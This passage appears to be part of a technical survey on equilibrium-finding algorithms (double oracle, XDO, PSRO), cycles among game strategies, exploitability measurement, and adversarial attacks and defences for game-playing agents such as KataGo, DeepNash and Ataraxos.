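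Some of the other bounds also depend on how the method breaks ties between equally good choices.

| Type of game | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|
| Zero-sum, players can't see each other's moves | random starting policies |
| Zero-sum, players see the full state | random starting policies, worst choice among tied best responses |
| Not zero-sum, in tree form | worst starting policies and equilibria |
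| Zero-sum, in tree form, players see the full state | worst starting policies, equilibria and best responses |

In the last case, double oracle keeps adding policies for one player that are best responses but improve nothing. Requiring each new policy to make some minimum improvement would avoid this. Zhang and Sandholm leave open whether this requirement guarantees a polynomial number of iterations in zero-sum tree games.

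### Fewer iterations and better choices

McAleer and colleagues' method, XDO, lets players mix their policies at every information set rather than choose one policy for the whole game. In the game with 20 tables, three policies that differ from one another at every table are enough to allow every combination of actions. Each iteration except the last adds a new action at some information set, so the number of iterations can't exceed the number of information sets. In Leduc poker, a small test game, XDO was less exploitable after seven iterations than PSRO was after 150.

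Fewer iterations don't always mean fewer samples. Each time XDO solves a restricted game to within its error threshold, it halves the threshold, which roughly quadruples the work. After 20 halvings, one restricted game can take about a trillion (4^20) times as much work as the first. *Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle for Extensive-Form Games* (2023) concludes that XDO's sample complexity is exponential in the number of information sets in the worst case. *Sample-Efficient Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) attributes the problem to the shrinking threshold and proposes a variant that learns from random samples of the game.

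Another approach is to choose more carefully which policies to add. Standard PSRO decides what to train against using only the payoffs between policies it already has. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* that for any such rule and any N, there is a game with N strategies in which the method either never reaches an equilibrium or has to add all N. In some of these games, the equilibrium uses only three strategies, and a rule that uses the full payoff table reaches it in at most five iterations. With N = 100, the restricted rule needs at least 99 iterations.

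No one has the full payoff table of a large game, so Zhang and colleagues estimate the missing information. Their program trains several candidate policies against different mixtures of the current population. For each candidate, it estimates how exploitable the population's best mixture would be if that candidate joined, then adds the candidate with the lowest estimate. In their experiments, this produced less exploitable policies than earlier PSRO methods did with the same amount of play. They don't have a general bound on the number of iterations.

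*Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, 2026) improves how a new policy joins the mixture. An earlier method resets all policies to equal weights whenever one joins, discarding what it has learned about the older ones. The new method gives the new policy the weight it would have had if it had been there from the start. This takes only one calculation, because a policy's total payoff over past rounds is the number of rounds times its payoff against the opponent's average play. If two older policies have weights 2 and 1 and the new one gets a weight of 3, the player uses them with probabilities 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2.

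If the total cost of adding policies grows at most linearly with k, the final number of policies, the exploitability after T rounds is of order √(k/T). The earlier method's bound is √(k log k / T), about twice as large for k = 100. But the new bound covers only deviations to policies in the final population, and it doesn't limit k, which could still be in the hundreds of billions in the number-picking game.

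### Cycles among equally strong policies

A population can also keep changing without getting better. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that trains only against its latest version moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Each version beats the one before it, but none is better overall.

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, propose that many games combine such cycles with differences in skill. They compare a game's strategies to a spinning top, where height represents skill and the width at each height represents how many strategies of similar skill beat one another in cycles. There are few ways to play perfectly or as badly as possible, but many ways to play moderately well.

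On this view, the population a program needs depends on the width of the top at the program's current level. Czarnecki and colleagues group strategies into layers by finding the equilibrium of the game, removing the strategies it uses, and repeating with the rest. If the population contains a complete layer, any new strategy that beats the whole population must come from a higher layer. If part of the layer is missing, the new strategy may only be another step in a cycle. Guaranteed progress therefore requires a population at least as large as the layer.

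That size can be enormous. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 (about 10^301) strategies. Two players can use their early moves to send each other 1,000-bit numbers while either could still win. They then play to a result set by the two numbers, where 2 beats 1, 3 beats 2, and so on, and 1 beats the largest number.

These strategies lose on purpose to certain opponents, and no serious player would use them, so the result is little help in estimating how many opponents a strong Go program has to meet. If the layers get smaller towards perfect play, strong programs may need fairly small populations. But engineers can't check this, because finding the size of a layer would require going through the whole game tree. Researchers have also beaten strong Go programs with strategies that the programs' training had not prepared them for. In the Disc game, which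 has cycles but no differences in skill, no population is large enough to prevent cycling.

### Why equilibrium policies protect players only in some games

In two-player zero-sum games, an equilibrium policy guarantees the value of the game even against an opponent who adapts, keeps a password or knows the policy in advance, so a player doesn't need to predict the opponent. A policy with an exploitability of 0.1 falls at most 0.1 short of that value. This guarantee holds regardless of the number of possible opponents, and the impossibility results for hindsight regret don't affect it.

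However, the guarantee requires a policy close to equilibrium in the full game, and a policy that does well against its training population may not meet that condition. Learning a near-equilibrium policy from records requires unilateral coverage.

With three players, even an exact equilibrium offers no such protection. Suppose each player picks heads or tails, and a player who differs from the other two pays each of them 1. Picking at random is an equilibrium in which each player earns 0 on average. But if two players switch to always picking heads, a third who keeps picking at random differs from them half the time and loses 1 per round on average.

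When interests partly coincide, players also have to agree on which equilibrium to play. In a two-player zero-sum game, any equilibrium policy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium policy for the other. Chicken, however, has two equilibria in which one driver dares and the other swerves. If each driver follows the equilibrium in which they are the one who dares, they crash and both earn 0.

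A player can still aim for its own minimax value. Tian and colleagues extend V-OL's guarantee to games with many players and mixed interests by treating all the other players as one hostile opponent. The minimax value never exceeds what the player would earn at a Nash equilibrium and can be far lower. In Chicken, it is 2, which a driver can guarantee by always swerving, while drivers who both swerve earn 6 each. In the matching game with ten actions, it is 0.1, a tenth of what each player earns when both cooperate.

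Programs that train with copies of themselves still need to agree with new partners on which action to choose. McAleer and colleagues note that self-play often finds an approximate equilibrium in cooperative games, but that the resulting programs can fail with partners they haven't trained with. In the matching game, one pair of programs might learn to choose action 3 and another pair action 7. Each pair earns 1 in every round, but if they swap partners and keep their policies, all four programs earn 0.

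## Measured weaknesses of agents trained in very large games

Nobody can prove that a neural network playing Go or Stratego is close enough to equilibrium to be safe from every opponent, so researchers have to measure how exploitable it is.

### Exact measurements

Measuring exploitability exactly requires computing a best response to each player's policy. With the opponent's policy fixed, a program can work backwards through the responding player's information sets and pick the best action at each one. This is much faster than solving the game because the opponent's policy doesn't change, but the program must still visit every information set.

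For this reason, most papers have measured exploitability only in tiny games. The usual choice, Leduc poker, has 936 information sets. A training run of ten million steps visits each of them over 10,000 times on average, so the test is little evidence of how an algorithm plays in situations it has never seen. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) introduced software that measures exploitability in games with up to 27 million information sets, usually in 30 to 90 seconds. The software stores each player's policy separately, in a form about 1,000 times more compact than the game tree.

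Exploitability here is half the sum of the two players' possible gains, with a win scored as 1 and a loss as −1. This equals the best average result for an opponent who knows the policy and plays each side half the time. At 0, this opponent can only break even, and at 1 it wins every game. At 0.14, it wins 57% of games if there are no draws.

### Seven algorithms on five games

Rudolph and colleagues used liar's dice and four nine-cell board games in which players can't see each other's moves. A player who tries an occupied cell chooses another in the ordinary versions but loses the turn in the "abrupt" versions.

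| Game | States | Information sets | Player 1's average result at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's dice, two five-sided dice each | 236 million | 15.7 million | 0.02 |
| Dark Hex | 19.1 billion | 6.1 million | 1.00 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 29.3 billion | 27.3 million | 0.38 |
| Phantom noughts and crosses | 19.9 billion | 6.0 million | 0.67 |
| Abrupt phantom noughts and crosses | 27.1 billion | 23.3 million | 0.55 |

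Rudolph and colleagues compared three ordinary policy-gradient methods (PPO, PPG and MMD) with four algorithms designed for games. A policy-gradient method plays against itself and raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. The three tested here also reward some randomness and limit how much one update can change the policy. For every algorithm and game, the researchers tried 50 combinations of settings three times each, then ran the best five ten more times each, for a total of 7,000 runs of ten million steps.

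| Family | Exploitability after ten million steps |
|---|---|
| Policy gradients: PPO, PPG, MMD | lowest overall, with little difference between the three |
| Regularised self-play: R-NaD | close to policy gradients in some games, usually higher |
| Fictitious play: NFSP | close to policy gradients in some games, usually higher |
| Double oracle: PSRO | above 0.72 for about nine settings in ten in each board game |
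| Counterfactual regret: ESCHER | uncompetitive in every game |

In a separate check that used an approximate measure, MMD reached about 0.14 in phantom noughts and crosses and 0.20 in abrupt Dark Hex. PSRO found exact equilibria of Dark Hex in some runs. Training each best response for longer didn't help PSRO, because the total number of steps was fixed and it could therefore train fewer best responses.

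The weight on randomness had a large effect on how well the policy-gradient methods performed. They did best when it was between 0.05 and 0.2, but popular software libraries set it to at most 0.01 by default. Earlier papers that found these methods weak may have used too little randomness.

The comparison covers only one algorithm from each of the older families, although PSRO alone has dozens of variants. Four of the five games are quite similar to each other, and preliminary tests suggested that all the algorithms were still improving after ten million steps. The ranking could therefore change with longer runs or in other games.

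In phantom noughts and crosses, a version of CFR that passed through the whole game tree 512 times reached an exploitability of 0.0004, about 350 times lower than MMD's 0.14. But MMD used far fewer games than the worst-case theory for learning from play suggests. Even with only one action per information set, the formula of Bai and colleagues gives 6 million/0.14², or about 300 million games, ignoring constants. MMD had played at most two million, since a game of noughts and crosses takes at least five moves.

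### Training an opponent to find weaknesses

No program can go through all the information sets of Stratego or all the states of Go, so researchers freeze the agent and train an opponent to beat it. The opponent's results give a lower bound on exploitability, because a best response would do at least as well. If the opponent wins 97% of games and the players swap sides evenly, exploitability is at least 0.94 on the scale from 0 to 1. If the opponent wins no games, the agent may be strong, or the training may have missed a weakness.

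Timbers and colleagues used this approach against a copy of the board-game program AlphaZero. Their trained opponent won 90% of games when AlphaZero played without search and 65% when it searched 800 steps before each move. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that uses less computation. It looks for situations in which an agent plays badly, without training an opponent. A mistake found this way contributes to exploitability only if an opponent can bring the situation about.

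### Attacks on a superhuman Go program

In the best-known measurement of this kind, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself for the equivalent of over 15,000 days on one V100 graphics processor. Its network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search looks ahead from the current position.

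The attackers could get the output of KataGo's network for any position but couldn't see its weights. They trained their own network in games against frozen versions of KataGo, using only their network's moves as training data. It first played early, weak versions, then moved on to stronger ones with more search once it won often enough.

The first attacker took 20 GPU-days to train, 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search by exploiting a rule about how games end. After a simple fix to KataGo, the attacker lost all 1,000 games. Repeating the training against the fixed version took 2,223 GPU-days, or 14% of KataGo's training compute, and produced an attacker that also beat the original KataGo.

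| KataGo's search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than any human when it uses 4,096 search steps per move. Ten million steps take over an hour per move on a good home computer, so more search is not a practical defence.

The attacker steers play towards positions in which KataGo misjudges whether a large group of its own stones is safe. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapses just one move before it loses the group. The attacker is otherwise a poor player, so there is a cycle in which amateurs beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals. KataGo is in this cycle despite being near the top in skill, although Czarnecki and colleagues had argued that such cycles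 become rarer as skill increases.

People can exploit the weakness too. After studying the attacker's games, a Go expert among the authors won over 90% of games against a KataGo program on a public server. The expert also won after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a professional would beat anyone. In ordinary play, however, Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) reports that humans can no longer compete with top programs on even terms, so the world's strongest professional received a two-stone head start and extra time in a match that year.

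Without further training, the same attacker won 6.1% of games against the program Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. A player this weak should win almost no games against either, so the vulnerability is not specific to KataGo. The experiment doesn't show whether programs for other games have similar vulnerabilities.

### Attempts to defend Go programs

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions typical of the attack. The old attacker soon stopped winning. After another 1,155 GPU-days of training, the attacker won 47% of games against the improved KataGo at 4,096 search steps.

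In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. One alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo against it, for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly instead of combining information from small neighbourhoods step by step. They then trained new attackers against each defended program.

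| Defence | Search steps per move | New attacker's win rate | Attacker's training relative to the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Training on attack positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | – |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% | under 5% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | – |

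The defences made attacks harder. The attacker in the third row won only 4% of games once the program searched 4,096 steps per move. But no defence held against every new attacker, and all but the first attacker in the table used variants of the original weakness. To people, the variants look much the same and are equally easy to counter. The networks were trained on many examples of the weakness but still hadn't learned the general rule.

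The nine-round procedure resembles double oracle, because each round adds a response to the current program. The program usually beat all the earlier attackers, but a response to nine attackers can still be far from a response to all possible attackers. Finding new attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defence.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that a later design combining the two kinds of network reduced the success rate of the original type of attack from 70% to 24%. The paper leaves other attacks to future work. Tseng and colleagues found that resisting a fixed attack is relatively easy, so the result doesn't show how the design would do against an attacker trained to beat it.

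Changing the network didn't remove the weakness, so Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play training, in which a program plays only against opponents that choose moves the way it does. Like Wang and colleagues, they suggest training against a varied population instead, as PSRO does. But when Rudolph and colleagues compared algorithms, the original version of PSRO was among the most exploitable in their games.

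### Superhuman play in Stratego

Stratego is a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag. One side's pieces can be arranged in over 10^33 ways, and *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) estimates that the game has 10^535 states.

DeepMind's 2022 program DeepNash won 42 of 50 counted games on a Stratego website and reached third place in its rankings. In *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the former world champion Vincent de Boer expected DeepNash to do very well at the world championship. It played there in 2023, winning 19 games and losing 9, and it lost most of its games against the highest-ranked players. According to Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, most top players had left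 the website by the time DeepNash was tested on it. The website's users also didn't know that they were facing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for weaknesses in it.

Sokota and colleagues built a stronger program, Ataraxos, with far less training.

| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Training games | 5.5 billion | 163 million |
| Training examples | 5 to 10 trillion | about 50 billion |
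| Estimated cost | $3 million to $4.5 million | under $8,000 |

Ataraxos learns by self-play, like the policy-gradient methods above. It starts with large updates and a strong push towards random play, and gradually reduces both. This prevents the policy from cycling without leaving it too random at the end. Ataraxos also trains only on moves that turned out much better or worse than expected, which makes each round of training about 2.5 times as fast.

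In 2025, the Stratego program Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most successful Stratego player in history, and won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. Niemeijer knew that the program wouldn't adapt, had three weeks to look for weaknesses, and earned extra money for every win or draw. At that year's world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 games against visitors.

This is a much better test than DeepNash's first one, because a motivated expert tried to exploit a fixed policy. It is still a weak substitute for a trained best response. Go enthusiasts and professionals used KataGo for about three years without reporting the weakness the attackers found, so 20 games by one person can't rule out a similar weakness in Ataraxos.

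### Other games

The same methods work in Barrage Stratego, a version with eight pieces per player. Ataraxos won four 50-game series against three of the four top-ranked players, including three series without search. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program trained for seven days on four GPUs to play Generals.io, a real-time strategy game with hidden information. The program came first in all ten weekly rankings during two months of public play and beat the two strongest humans by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. Its training took 260 billion steps, according to the project's web page, *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*.

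Programs reached superhuman play earlier in no-limit poker. Brown and Sandholm reported in 2018 that their program Libratus had beaten top professionals in the two-player game, and in 2019 they presented a superhuman program for more than two players. Physics Today's *AI researchers solve game theory behind Stratego* (2022) gives Texas hold'em 10^164 states, which must refer to a no-limit version, since the limit game has only about 3 × 10^17. Poker hides much less information than Stratego. A player can hold only 1,326 different pairs of cards, so a program can consider each one, but no program can list Stratego's 10^33 arrangements of pieces.

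A win over professionals is harder to interpret in games with more than two players, because even an exact equilibrium strategy does not protect a player against the others. Diplomacy is one such game, with seven players who form and break alliances. For the version without negotiation, Bakhtin and colleagues combined planning with reinforcement learning that keeps the policy close to human play. Staying close to human play helps a program act as other players expect, but a tournament shows only how well it does against the people who take part.

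In Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own, Ataraxos gets a perfect score in 78% of two-player games and 90% of three-player games. It plays these games with partners from its own training, so the scores don't show how well it would cooperate with unfamiliar partners.

### The share of positions that training visited

Each training step visits at most one new state, so the fraction of states visited during training is at most the number of steps divided by the number of states.

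| Game and program | Training steps | States | Largest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom noughts and crosses, one run | 10^7 | 2 × 10^10 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex, one run | 10^7 | 2.9 × 10^10 | 1 in 2,900 |
| Go, KataGo | below 2 × 10^15 | 10^172 | 2 × 10^-157 |
| Stratego, Ataraxos | 2 × 10^11 | 10^535 | 2 × 10^-524 |

The KataGo figure is deliberately high. It assumes that each GPU produced a million new positions per second over a total of 15,000 GPU-days, or about 1.3 × 10^15 positions.

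These shares exaggerate how little of the relevant game a program's training covers, because most of the states would never arise between sensible players. But training covers only a tiny share of sensible play too. Ataraxos's training games lasted about 1,280 moves on average. If only 100 of those moves offered a choice between two reasonable options, there would be 2^100 (about 10^30) sensible ways to play, and 163 million games could cover at most about one in 10^22 of them.

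The share of a game that an agent visits in training is also a poor guide to its strength. DeepNash trained on at least 100 times as many examples as Ataraxos, but it didn't reach the level of the top human players.

### Where theory and experiment agree

The KataGo results fit the theory that learning from recorded games requires unilateral coverage. Self-play mostly records what happens when both players follow nearly the same policy. The attacker deviates from that policy and reaches positions that KataGo's training had hardly covered, where a learner can be badly wrong even if it wins often elsewhere.

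The results also show that a high win rate doesn't imply a small Nash gap. A policy with a small gap can't lose 97% of its games to any opponent in a game that is even when players swap sides. KataGo was never close to equilibrium by this measure, so its defeat doesn't contradict any theorem about equilibrium policies or algorithms guaranteed to find them.

No one could have predicted this weakness from theory alone, because KataGo might have evaluated the unfamiliar positions correctly by generalizing from familiar ones, as it does in most games against people.

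### Why programs play well in positions they have never seen

The lower bounds grow with the number of states or information sets, but they concern the worst game of a given size, so they are consistent with agents playing well after seeing only a small part of a game. The main candidate explanations for this strong play are generalisation, search during play, and games that are easier than the worst case.

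Generalisation means applying what a program learned in one position to others. A neural network does this through shared weights, as the linear methods do, but it may represent similar positions as different, or different positions as similar. The defended Go networks did not generalise between two variants of one weakness, although an amateur would see the connection.

Search reduces the need for stored knowledge, because a program can examine the current position. Before each move, Ataraxos samples likely arrangements of the hidden pieces, plays out candidate moves up to 40 moves ahead, and shifts its policy towards the better ones. Search raised its Stratego rating from 2,095 to 2,218 points, a difference that normally corresponds to winning about 67% of games. In Barrage Stratego, the network could already beat the best humans without search. It scored 55% against Niemeijer, counting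 draws as half a win, and search raised this to 67%.

Search can also repeat the network's errors. Ataraxos predicts both players' moves with its own network, which may be wrong about an unfamiliar opponent. When Sokota and colleagues removed the penalty that keeps Ataraxos's search close to the network's original policy, its rating fell to 1,733, far below that of the network without search. In Go, KataGo's search relies on the same network that misjudges the critical positions, which helps explain why the attack still works after ten million steps.

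Playing these games well may require much less information than their size suggests. Dark Hex is an extreme case, because Rudolph and colleagues found a simple plan with which player 1 always wins. The game has six million information sets, but player 1 only needs to know what to do in the few that this plan reaches.

These experiments can't separate generalisation from benign structure, because a network can generalise only if similar positions call for similar play. One test would keep the rules of a large game but assign wins and losses to its final positions at random. The number of states would stay the same, but a visited position would reveal nothing about its neighbours. The lower bounds imply that no learner could then get close to equilibrium after visiting a tiny share of the game, whatever network it used.
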